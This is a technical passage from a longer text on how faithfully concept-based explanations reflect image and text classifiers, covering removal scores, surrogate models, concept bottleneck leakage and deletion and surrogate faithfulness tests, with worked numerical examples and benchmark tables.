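Sending the concepts through the model's own head partly resolves the zebra counterexample. The head doesn't use the mane, so if an explainer passes stripes and mane to it as separate activations, removing the mane correctly changes nothing. But a trained layer that translates concepts into activations, such as the one in MACE's output generator, can reintroduce the error. If that layer learns to compute $a$ from the mane concept, the outputs match perfectly, and removing the mane concept lowers the probability to 0.119.

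Concepts can also match the outputs while leaving out a backup feature. The earlier model recognises a zebra by either stripes or a mane. Suppose an explainer's concepts include the stripes but leave the mane in the remainder. The head gives a zebra probability of 0.95 for both the original activations and the reconstruction, so the output-matching loss is zero. Removing the stripes from the reconstruction lowers the probability to 0.05, for a score of 0.90, but removing them from the original activations has no effect because the mane is still there, so the correct score is 0. Anyone who uses such an explainer should therefore keep the remainder when calculating removal scores.

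As with MACE's relevances, running the head on rebuilt activations doesn't test the importance scores a reader sees. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) point out in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that even random importances pass this test.

Another defence is to claim only that the explanation holds for ordinary inputs. Conditional removal, which Covert and colleagues defend, makes this claim exact, because its scores depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that occur in the data. A surrogate that matches the model on all of those inputs has the same scores. If the outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the scores differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, because averaging can't increase the largest difference.

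The drawback is the same as for the loan model with income and postcode. Removing only the stripes or only the mane scores zero in both models, and that score is no use to an auditor who wants to know whether a decision would change if only the applicant's gender changed.

The claim also stops being valid when the inputs change. If horses start to appear, the surrogate will give them a zebra probability of 0.881 and the model will give them 0.119. Bjøru and colleagues point out more generally that people must interpret an explanation in the context in which it was generated.

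The most modest defence of fidelity, that it is necessary but not sufficient, holds for a surrogate that claims to account for the model's whole output, but not for a single removal score. "Removing the stripes lowers the probability by 0.55" can be true even if nobody can explain the rest of the prediction.

An explanation can give the same top class as the network for almost every image without matching the network's probabilities. Kumar and Ahuja compared several concept methods on a ResNet-50 that classified objects. They multiplied each method's concept activations by its importances, added the results to get an output for each class, and compared these with the network's outputs. The factorisation method Invertible Concept-Based Explanation gave the same top class for 98.9% of images, but its probabilities differed from the network's by an average of 0.628 on a scale from 0 to 1. A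 sparse autoencoder gave the same top class for 99.2% of images, and its probabilities were much closer to the network's, with an average difference of 0.195.

The comparison puts some methods at a disadvantage, such as CRAFT, whose Sobol indices were never meant to add up to a logit. Still, the results show that an explanation can agree with the model on the top class and differ from it substantially in other ways.

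Kumar and Ahuja call an explanation completely faithful if a surrogate can reproduce the model's output from it for every possible input. They measure whether the outputs match on test images, which is a much weaker condition. The possible inputs include photographs with a concept removed, so a completely faithful explanation would also let the surrogate give the right scores for removals from the input. A researcher can't test every possible input but can add some altered photographs to the test set.

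### Matching the model under interventions

In the zebra example, one altered input is enough to rule out every surrogate above except the one with $w = 1$. Only that surrogate matches the model in giving a photograph with a mane and no stripes a probability of 0.119. In general, if the surrogate's output is within $\varepsilon$ of the model's on the original input and within $\varepsilon'$ on the altered input, the error in the removal score is at most $\varepsilon + \varepsilon'$.

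*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) applies this idea to text. A causal proxy model is a second language model that learns how the original model's output changes when someone edits a concept. As *MCCE* (2024) describes the simplest version, training works like this:

1. Take a text and an edited copy in which a person has changed one concept, such as the quality of the service in a restaurant review.
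2. Run the original model on the edited copy and record its output.
3. Give the proxy the unedited text, followed by a special token that stands for the change, such as "service from bad to good".
4. Train the proxy to produce the output recorded in step 2.

For a new review, the estimated effect of the change is

$$P(x, t_{c \to c'}) - N(x)$$

where $N$ is the original model, $P$ is the proxy and $t_{c \to c'}$ is the token for changing the concept from $c$ to $c'$. Suppose the original model gives a review a 0.40 probability of being positive, and the proxy predicts 0.75 for a version with good service. The estimated effect is then 0.35. The 0.40 comes from the original model itself, so any error is in the proxy's 0.75.

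The proxies estimated the effects of edits to the CEBaB restaurant reviews better than earlier methods did, whether they learned from human edits or sampled reviews, though human edits gave better results. A sampled review is a real review by someone else that has the desired concept labels, so it is cheaper than a human edit but a much less exact comparison. One of the best earlier explainers improved only slightly when given the same extra data, which suggests that the way the proxies use the data matters too.

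A second version of the proxy stores each concept in its own part of the hidden state. It did better than the token version when both learned from sampled reviews and slightly worse when both learned from human edits.

Training a surrogate on interventions guarantees little about interventions left out of the training. Suppose every photograph shows both stripes and a mane, and the model outputs 0.95 if at least one is present and 0.05 if neither is. A surrogate that always outputs 0.95 matches the model on the original photographs and on every photograph with one feature removed. It fails only when both are removed. Covering every combination of $m$ concepts takes $2^m$ versions of each input, the same number that exact Shapley values require.

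The proxy also learns the effect of any unintended changes in the edits, such as a warmer tone throughout the review. This problem is worse with sampled reviews, because two customers can agree on the food and service and still write very differently.

A proxy can also be accurate without explaining much. It can estimate the effect of better service, but it is as large as the model it imitates, so a reader can't use it to see how the model arrives at that effect. Kumar and Ahuja argue for simple surrogates because a reader has to be able to follow the step from the explanation to the output.

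Finally, matching a model's outputs under changes to the input does not establish its internal mechanism. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that explanations in that field should describe causal mechanisms and be falsifiable. Two networks could both recognise zebras by either stripes or a mane and agree on every possible photograph. In one, the mane detector might stay idle whenever stripes are present, while in the other both detectors are always active. An engineer who plans to remove the stripe detector needs to know about this difference, although an auditor who only wants to know how decisions respond to changes in the input can ignore it.

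## Models that predict from their own concepts

An explainer that imitates a model may give different outputs from the model on inputs unlike those used for training. Some researchers avoid this by building a classifier that predicts from the concepts themselves, so there is no separate explainer whose outputs could differ. They often call such a classifier faithful by design. The concept values in its explanation are the ones that produced the output, but a concept's listed contribution can still differ from its removal score, and the concept's name can be wrong.

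### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from linear regression, where each feature adds its value times a fixed weight. They keep the sum but replace the features with learned concepts and let the weights depend on the input:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is how strongly concept $i$ is present, and $\theta_i(x)$ is its weight for this input. Neural networks calculate both, and each class has its own weights. If stripes have a value of 0.8 and a weight of 5 for zebra, they contribute 4 to the zebra logit.

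The contributions always add up to the logit, but that alone doesn't make the model interpretable. Suppose the "stripes" value is 1 for every photograph, and its weight is 4 for photographs of zebras and −4 for all others. The sum is exact, but the network that produces the weights does all the classifying, and "stripes" is just a label for the logit. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

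They therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x) \rVert$$

The gradient $\nabla_x f$ describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, and $J_h$ describes how the concepts respond. By the product rule, the difference between the two terms is $\sum_i h_i \nabla \theta_i$, the part of the response due to changes in the weights. In the "stripes" example the concept never changes, so the whole response comes from the weights, and the penalty discourages this. When the penalty is small, the model behaves almost like a linear model with fixed weights, but only near the original input.

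To learn the concepts, $h$ is trained as an autoencoder to rebuild the input from a few active concepts. A person then has to interpret the concepts.

With the penalty, accuracy on handwritten digits fell only slightly, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting. On records from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, the model reached 82.02% accuracy, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. When an image model misclassified a deer as a ship, the explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer".

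To test faithfulness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola remove a concept by setting its weight to zero and record how far the probability falls. They consider this more reliable than blacking out pixels. But the logit is a sum of concept terms, so removing one always lowers the logit by exactly that term. The model with the constant "stripes" concept would pass this test too, so passing is weak evidence that the classifier responds to stripes in a photograph.

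### FaCT

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, get input-dependent weights from the classifier's own layers instead of a separate network. They use B-cos layers, in which a unit with a weight vector $\hat w$ of length one calculates

$$(\hat w \cdot x)\; \lvert\cos(\hat w, x)\rvert^{B-1}$$

The cosine measures how closely the input points in the same direction as the weights. With $B$ above 1, a poor match shrinks the output. For any particular input the cosine is fixed, so the layer multiplies $x$ by a matrix $\tilde W(x)$. The layers have no constant offsets, so a stack of them is also equivalent to a single matrix that changes with the input.

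Parchami-Araghi and colleagues take trained B-cos networks, leave their weights unchanged, and insert a TopK sparse autoencoder with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts at a chosen layer. The autoencoder has no offsets either. The layers above receive only its reconstruction, so each class logit is a sum over concepts $i$ and image positions $p$:

$$z_k = \sum_i \underbrace{\sum_p \tilde W_{k,i,p}(u)\, u_{i,p}}_{\text{contribution of concept } i}$$

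where $u_{i,p}$ is the activation of concept $i$ at position $p$. The same reasoning applied to the lower layers divides each concept's activation among the pixels. In a photograph of a school bus, an early "yellow" concept contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" logit. Concepts can also be traced to earlier concepts, and an early "curve" concept contributed 2.9% of the activation of a later "wheel" concept.

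FaCT has no remainder because the model itself predicts from the reconstruction. But this makes it a new classifier, and its contributions add up to its own logits, not to those of the original B-cos network. The change lowered accuracy by less than 3% on ImageNet and by less than 1% on a dataset of 200 bird species. It also added little computation. One network took 108–112 seconds to process 50,000 images, up from 104.

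Parchami-Araghi and colleagues designed the C²-score to measure whether a concept responds to similar things in different images. Another vision model, DINOv2, assigns features to the pixels behind a concept. The score is how similar those features are across images, minus the similarity expected for a random concept. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the B-cos network's own channels.

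In a study, 38 volunteers also found FaCT's concepts much more interpretable than the channels. Early-layer concepts scored about 0.5 points higher on a five-point scale when shown with maps of the relevant pixels. But the chart of this comparison includes only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without the maps. Concepts chosen for their low scores will usually score somewhat higher when rated again, so the maps may not explain the whole gain.

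The contributions also did well in a deletion test like CRAFT's, which removes the top-ranked concepts first. The top logit and the accuracy fell faster when Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ranked concepts by contribution than when they used gradients or Sobol indices. The Sobol indices were at a disadvantage, because with so many concepts the researchers could run only 4 sampling designs instead of the 32 that CRAFT uses, and even 4 took more than 32,000 runs per image.

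At early layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. The cause was a small set of concepts active in every image, which Parchami-Araghi and colleagues think represent average activations. Removing them may damage the model mainly by pushing its activations off-distribution, so the collapse is weak evidence about concepts that a person could name. When the researchers deleted only the other concepts, ranking by contribution still worked best.

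### When a contribution equals a removal score

If the last step of a model is linear with fixed weights, the two measures agree on the logit scale. Class $k$ then has the logit

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_i w_{k,i}\, c_i$$

and setting concept $c_i$ to zero lowers it by $w_{k,i} c_i$, which is the concept's contribution. In the wolf example, the grey coat's contribution to the wolf logit and its logit removal score are both 3. The two would differ if the score were in probability or the replacement value were not zero.

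The measures can disagree if the weights change with the input. For example, a single B-cos unit with $B = 2$ that responds only to manes has weights of 0 for grass and 1 for mane. For a photograph with a grass value of 3 and a mane value of 4, the cosine is 4/5, so the output is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2.

| Concept | Contribution | Output without it | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0 | 4 | −0.8 |
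| Mane | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |

Grass contributes nothing because its weight is zero, but removing it raises the output from 3.2 to 4. The grass had made the input match the unit's weights less closely, which reduced the weight on the mane. A list of contributions would therefore not show that the grass counted against the class.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues conclude that FaCT's scores reveal each concept's "exact impact" on the classification. That is correct if "impact" means a concept's share of the logit, but not if it means the effect of removing the concept. Their deletion test is useful because it checks whether ranking concepts by their contribution also works for removal, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

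Removing a concept from the photograph can also give a score that differs from the concept's contribution, even when the last step is linear. Suppose a zebra logit is $3 \times \text{stripes} + 2 \times \text{mane}$, with both concepts at 1. Painting over the stripes also makes the mane harder to recognise, lowering its value to 0.6. The logit falls from 5 to 1.2, so the removal score is 3.8, while the stripes' contribution is 3. The contribution describes only the calculation after the concept layer, so someone who wants to know how the classifier would treat an unstriped zebra needs the removal score from the photograph.

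In a self-explaining network, painting over the stripes can change both the concept values and their weights. The gradient penalty keeps the weights nearly constant for small changes, but removing all the stripes is a large change.

### A classifier trained with its explanation

*A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, by Sarkar and colleagues, describes a design between a post hoc explainer and a model that predicts from its concepts. A shared encoder feeds two branches. One branch is an ordinary classifier, which makes the prediction. The other turns the encoder's activations into concepts and predicts the class from those. The training loss is

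$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_R + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_F$$

where $\mathcal{L}_C$ penalises wrong predictions, $\mathcal{L}_R$ penalises a poor reconstruction of the image from the concepts, and the fidelity loss $\mathcal{L}_F$ penalises differences between the two branches. Unlike an explainer for a finished model, this training can also change the classifier, which may make its decisions easier to reproduce from the concepts.

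Sarkar and colleagues separated the branches so that explaining the predictions wouldn't cost much accuracy. The table gives their results without concept labels.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the classifier | Accuracy from the concepts | Same class from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 91.68% | 90.86% | 99.11% |
| ImageNet | 65.09% | 59.73% | 90.22% |

On ImageNet, the concepts therefore point to a different class from the actual prediction for about one image in ten.

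To test whether the concepts mattered, the researchers set the most active ones to zero and predicted the class from what remained. Accuracy fell to 43.19% on CIFAR10 and 34.52% on ImageNet. These figures come from the concept branch, so they show only that the explanation depends on its concepts. The classifier's own prediction doesn't pass through the concepts, so setting any of them to zero leaves it unchanged, and every removal score for that prediction is zero.

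### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from the input, such as the colour of a bird's belly, and then predicts the class from those concepts. Researchers train it on images labelled with both the concepts and the class, training the two stages either one at a time or together. A person can correct a wrongly predicted concept and let the model recalculate the class.

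This design fixes the names in advance, but it doesn't prevent leakage, in which a concept's score contains information beyond what its name describes. Suppose a model has to separate warblers from goldfinches, and every bird in the data has a yellow belly. The model gives warblers a "yellow belly" score of 0.95 and goldfinches 0.85, then classifies every bird above 0.9 as a warbler. Every classification is correct, although belly colour can't distinguish the species. An explanation that attributes the classifications entirely to "yellow belly" describes the calculation correctly but misleads anyone who takes the name literally.

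*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage by comparing how much the predicted concept $\hat C_i$ and the true concept $C_i$ reveal about the class $Y$:

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the bird example, the predicted concept carries one bit of information about the species, while the true concept carries none. A score can also leak information about another concept, such as the shape of the beak.

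*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead measures leakage as how far a model's accuracy exceeds the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts. In the bird example that maximum is 50%, so the leakage is 50 percentage points. A correct intervention can make a leaky model less accurate. If an expert confirms that each bird has a yellow belly and sets the score to 1, the model calls them all warblers and its accuracy falls to 50%.

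To improve accuracy, concept embedding models use a longer list of numbers for each concept, which leaves more room for leakage. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the parts of such a model, using a standard set of bird photographs. A classifier that used the embeddings was more accurate than one that used the visible concept scores, by 5.30 percentage points in the study's "by-class" setting and 16.34 points in its harder "by-instance" setting. The embeddings evidently contained information about the species that the scores didn't show.

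*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run for each. Both measures in the table are zero if the predictions carry no more information than the true concepts.

| Design | Extra information about the class | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
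| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based design looks best, but it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept scores don't have to carry extra information. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model predicts the class from its concepts.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round each concept to present or absent before predicting the class. In the bird example, both species would then score 1, so the hidden signal would be lost. Joint training could still lead the model to encode the species by getting some concepts wrong, for instance by marking every goldfinch as having a red crown, but checking the concepts against true labels would expose this.

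*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalises the model during training for passing extra information through the concepts. The penalty reduced leakage even when the researchers left out many concepts. Leaving out relevant concepts is a hard test because the model can then gain accuracy by encoding the missing information in the remaining ones.

### Bottlenecks added to a finished network

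Labelling concepts in every training image takes a lot of work. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model avoids this by taking its concept labels from another dataset or from a model that connects images and text. It keeps a trained encoder $g$ fixed, learns a projection $\pi$ from the encoder's activations to concept scores, and trains a new classifier on those scores. The new classifier makes the prediction, so the model isn't a post hoc explainer, despite its name.

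Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, define a projection as faithful if it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim P_{\text{task}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi(g(x)),\, c)\big]$$

where $c$ holds the true concept labels, $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, and $P_{\text{task}}$ is the distribution of images that the classifier will face. "Faithful" here means that the scores match the named concepts as well as possible. The definition doesn't mention the class prediction, so it covers exactly what an exact sum of contributions leaves open.

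High accuracy doesn't show that a projection is faithful in this sense. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the learned concepts with random directions in the activations and trained only the classifier. As they added random directions, accuracy on CIFAR-100 approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Published methods with meaningful concepts were only slightly more accurate than a classifier using the same number of random directions.

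This is because the classifier can recover the original activations. If two "concepts" are $a_1 + a_2$ and $a_1 - a_2$, adding them gives $2a_1$ and subtracting them gives $2a_2$. More generally, if the activations lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, $m$ random directions are almost always enough to reconstruct them. With a linear classifier, the contributions of these meaningless concepts would also add up exactly to each logit.

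To check this directly, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of objects with a known shape, colour and texture. They compared the trained classifier with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. There were 36 classes, so random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.03.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy: trained classifier | Class accuracy: fixed rule |
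|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Task images, 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Similar images with several objects that share the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Images that look very different | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

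The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy hid failures that the fixed rule revealed. Average concept accuracy can also mislead. With labels from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions, concept accuracy was 0.85 but class accuracy was only 0.04. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO struggled to detect the concepts. Since most concepts are absent from any one image, a projection can probably get high concept accuracy by predicting "absent" nearly every time.

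They identify two sources of failure. One is a difference between the images that teach the concept and the images in the task. A direction for "striped" learned from fabric may not work on animals. To estimate the risk, they train another classifier on the activations to tell the two sets of images apart. The easier this is, the less they trust the projection. On the artificial images, this estimate correlated above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy, and it requires no concept labels for the task.

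The other source is systematic labelling error. If $\tilde c$ is the label used in training and $c^*$ is the true label, a linear projection still learns the right concept when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x))\, g(x)\big] = 0$$

The errors can be frequent as long as they are unrelated to the activations, which is why random errors in a quarter of the labels did little harm. A model that outputs "boat" whenever it detects water makes harmful errors, because the projection can learn to detect water instead of boats.

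Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest choosing a labelling model by the average correlation between errors and activations. Grounding DINO had the best score of the three, at 0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, but its labels led to by far the lowest accuracy under the fixed rule. The correlation is a poor guide by itself because the differences between models are small and it ignores the size of the errors.

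A faithful projection doesn't prevent leakage either. When Schmalwasser and colleagues trained the projection on true labels from the task, its concept error was zero, but the trained classifier still used extra information in the scores. The fixed rule can't use that information, but it gives wrong answers when the concepts are wrong. Checking a bottleneck model therefore requires comparing its concept scores with true labels and separately testing whether the classifier uses anything in those scores besides the named concepts.

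## How faithfulness is tested

Researchers have no list of the concepts a neural network's output depends on, so they can't check an explanation against one. They usually test it indirectly, by removing a concept the explanation ranks as important. If the explanation is faithful, the output should change a lot.

### Deletion, insertion and correlation

Fel and colleagues adapted three tests of this kind from earlier work on pixels. Concept deletion, or C-Deletion, works like this:

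1. Rank the concepts in an image by importance, according to the explanation.
2. Rebuild the activations from all the concepts, run the head and record the class logit.
3. Set the coefficient of the top concept to zero and run the head again.
4. Remove the next concept as well, and continue until none are left.
5. Plot the logits in order and measure the area under the curve.

A small area is good, because the logit should fall early if the most important concepts are removed first. Concept insertion (C-Insertion) starts with every coefficient at zero and puts the concepts back, most important first, so a large area is good.

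In the wolf example, the coat adds 3 to the wolf logit, and the ears and snow add 1 each. Deleting the coat first gives logits of 5, 2, 1 and 0, which average 2. Deleting it last gives 5, 4, 3 and 0, which average 3. The first order scores better because its average is lower.

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the concepts. The correlation test, C-µFidelity, also uses the sizes of the scores:

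1. Pick a random group of concepts $G$ of a fixed size $m$.
2. Add up the importance scores $\varphi_i$ of the concepts in the group.
3. Remove the whole group at once and record how far the logit falls.
4. Repeat with other groups, then calculate the correlation between the sums and the falls.

In symbols, this is

$$\mu F = \underset{|G| = m}{\text{corr}}\Big(\sum_{i \in G} \varphi_i,\; h_k(\hat a) - h_k(\hat a \text{ without } G)\Big)$$

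For pairs of concepts in the wolf photograph, the removal scores on the logit scale add up to 4, 4 and 2. Removing each pair lowers the logit by exactly its total, so the correlation between the totals and the drops is 1, the highest possible.

However, the test can't check whether the scores have the right signs. Because every group has the same size, adding 2 to every importance score raises every sum equally and leaves the correlation unchanged. An explanation could therefore have a score of +1 where the correct score is −1 and still get a perfect result.

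### The theorem for the penultimate layer

Fel and colleagues prove that four ways of scoring concepts get the best possible result on all three tests when the concepts come from the penultimate layer, just before the logits. One is occlusion, which removes each concept alone to compute the removal score. The others are the gradient multiplied by the concept's strength, integrated gradients, and RISE, which averages the output over random combinations of concepts that include the one being scored.

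The proof depends on the head being linear. If concept $i$ contributes $c_i$ to the class logit, then removing a group $G$ lowers the logit by exactly

$$\sum_{i \in G} c_i$$

The best concepts to remove first are therefore the ones with the largest contributions, whichever others have already been removed. All four methods rank concepts by these contributions. Their scores equal the contributions, or the contributions scaled by a positive number and shifted by a constant, so the correlation is always 1.

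The plain gradient that TCAV uses isn't one of the four, because it ignores how strongly a concept is present. Sobol indices aren't either, because with a linear head they are proportional to the square of the contribution. A concept that lowers the logit by 3 therefore ranks the same as one that raises it by 3.

The theorem doesn't show whether the concepts are good. If someone rebuilt the activations from random directions and ranked those by removal score, no other ranking of the same directions would do better on these tests.

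It also applies only to the logit. On the probability scale, the three pairs in the wolf photograph give these results:

| Pair removed | Sum of removal scores | Actual fall in wolf probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coat and ears | 0.680 | 0.445 |
| Coat and snow | 0.773 | 0.753 |
| Ears and snow | −0.046 | 0.000 |

The correlation drops to 0.95. This is still high, but softmax has already broken the guarantee.

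At earlier layers, the head itself is nonlinear, and concepts can substitute for one another. Suppose a model outputs 0.8 if a photograph shows stripes, a mane or both, and adds 0.1 if it also shows grass. When all three are present, the removal scores are 0 for the stripes, 0 for the mane and 0.1 for the grass. Ranking by removal score puts the grass first, which is the wrong choice:

| Order | Outputs during deletion | Average | Outputs during insertion | Average |
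|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, stripes, mane | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.625 | 0, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.475 |
| Stripes, mane, grass | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.475 | 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.625 |

The scores do even worse on the correlation test with pairs. The pair with the lowest total score, stripes and mane, causes the largest fall, so the correlation is −1. The Shapley values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 give a correlation of +1.

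Fel and colleagues ran the tests on four blocks of a ResNet-50 and found that eight scoring methods did better on average towards the end of the network. They conclude that importance estimates are more faithful there. But the same trend would appear if the tests just got easier, and the effect of removing a group is easier to predict towards the end because the layers above the cut are simpler.

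### A test that an explainer can win by definition

A removal score does well on the penultimate layer because the tests measure the same thing as the score. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, found this circularity in tests of explanations for text. One common test removes each word alone and correlates the effects with the explanation's scores. Since occlusion defines a word's importance as that effect, its correlation is always 1. Another test removes the top-scoring word and checks whether the predicted class changes. Occlusion also does best on this test when there are only two classes, because the word with the largest effect on the probability is also the one most likely to flip the decision.

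Zhou and Shah compared explainers on a RoBERTa model that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the predicted class's probability as words are removed, starting with the most important. Sufficiency is the average amount by which that probability stays below its full-sentence value as words are added back in the same order, so lower is better.

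| Explainer | Correlation with single removals | Decisions flipped by top word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.000 | 26.4% | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| LIME | 0.527 | 25.5% | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.369 | 23.0% | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Gradient | 0.162 | 10.5% | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Direct search | 0.438 | 25.0% | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| Random scores | 0.004 | 3.4% | 0.218 | 0.212 |

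Occlusion scores best on the two tests that remove one word, but LIME and SHAP score higher on comprehensiveness, which removes several words at once. For example, if a sentence calls a film "great", "superb" and "beautiful", removing any one of these words may not change the model's output.

The direct search looks for the word ranking with the best test score, without the usual step of defining importance first. A sentence of average length has 19 words, which can be ranked in about 120 million billion ways, so Zhou and Shah use a shortcut called beam search. It tries every word in first place, keeps the 100 most promising choices, tries every remaining word in second place after each, and so on. This takes slightly less time than LIME. Hase and colleagues had also searched directly for explanations that optimise comprehensiveness or sufficiency.

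Zhou and Shah found little sign that the search exploits quirks of the test. When they added random noise to the rankings, the explanations found by the search got worse slightly faster than the others on some measures but still scored better. They also needed the fewest removals to flip a decision, although the search hadn't optimised for that. Zhou and Shah therefore recommend using the search as an explainer.

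Their result also makes a high score less impressive, because any explainer can come first on some test, even if only one that measures how closely other explanations agree with it. A test can also be bad. Random importance scores came first, at 0.599, on a test that checks whether the probability rises steadily as words are put back from least to most important.

Agreement between tests is weaker support than it seems, because the tests may remove the concept in the same way. Li and colleagues compared faithfulness measures on concepts from neurons and sparse autoencoders in a small language model. Correlations between the measures averaged about 0.5, and were higher when the measures altered the activations in the same way or measured the change in the output in the same way.

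### SURF

Another approach is to compare a surrogate's outputs with the model's without changing the activations. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) use both approaches in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*. They describe their explainer as faithful to an image network's predictions, and they also mask concepts in the network to see how its performance changes.

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests because nobody can be sure that setting a concept to zero removes it completely and leaves the others intact, and because the altered activations may be off-distribution. Their alternative, SURF (short for Surrogate Faithfulness), takes a concept explanation and calculates a logit for each class $k$:

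$$\hat z_k = \sum_i \alpha_{k,i}\, s_{k,i}$$

Here $s_{k,i}$ is how strongly concept $i$ for class $k$ is present, and $\alpha_{k,i}$ is its importance. This surrogate needs no training.

SURF then measures two errors. One is the average absolute difference between the surrogate's logits and the model's, over all classes. The other is the probability error:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - \hat p_k|$$

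If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the probability error is 0.3 even though both predict the same class. Kumar and Ahuja use both logits and probabilities because logits have different scales in different networks, while probabilities can hide large errors on unlikely classes.

To check the measures themselves, they built explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. The perfect one uses the weights of the network's own final layer. The next keeps its directions but draws the importances at random, and the last draws the directions at random too. The error should be zero for the perfect explanation and should grow as more of the explanation becomes random. These are the average probability errors over ten runs:

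| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

The measure from ICE (Invertible Concept-Based Explanation) runs the head on rebuilt activations, so random importances get a perfect result. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small network to turn the concepts into activations, and it gives the random explanation a much better score than the perfect one. Kumar and Ahuja trained a second version of ConceptSHAP's measure to match the logits, and it gave 0.883 in all three cases.

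Only SURF ranks the three explanations correctly, but the check favors SURF because its surrogate has the same formula as the final layer, so the layer's own weights must get an error of zero. SURF also barely separates the two random explanations. The comparison doesn't show that deletion tests fail, because Kumar and Ahuja left them out. A deletion test would probably detect random importances, because they would put the concepts in the wrong order.

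The earlier figures for ICE and the sparse autoencoder come from a benchmark of seven explainers, with five concepts per class. The benchmark used a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into the classes of the Caltech-101 dataset. CDISCO finds concepts with singular value decomposition. MCD represents each concept by a group of directions instead of a single direction, and HU-MCD is a later version designed to find concepts that people understand more easily.

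| Explainer | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

CRAFT has about the same probability error as the completely random explanation, but it gives the right top class for nine images in ten. Its Sobol indices were not designed to add up to a logit.

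Results on two other tasks were also poor. For a network that detects attributes of faces, the surrogates' accuracy ranged from 19.6% for CRAFT to 96.6% for MCD. For a network that estimates people's ages, the average error was 3.67 years for the sparse autoencoder and 32.6 years for CDISCO. Kumar and Ahuja think the errors arise partly because most of the methods look for a class's concepts only in images of that class, so the concepts represent other images badly.

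Adding concepts didn't reliably help. CDISCO, ICE, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP hardly improved or got worse on at least one of the two errors, while MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off. HU-MCD was better than MCD only when both had few concepts. Its designers had claimed, based on a deletion test, that it was more faithful in general, so the choice of test can affect which explainer looks better.

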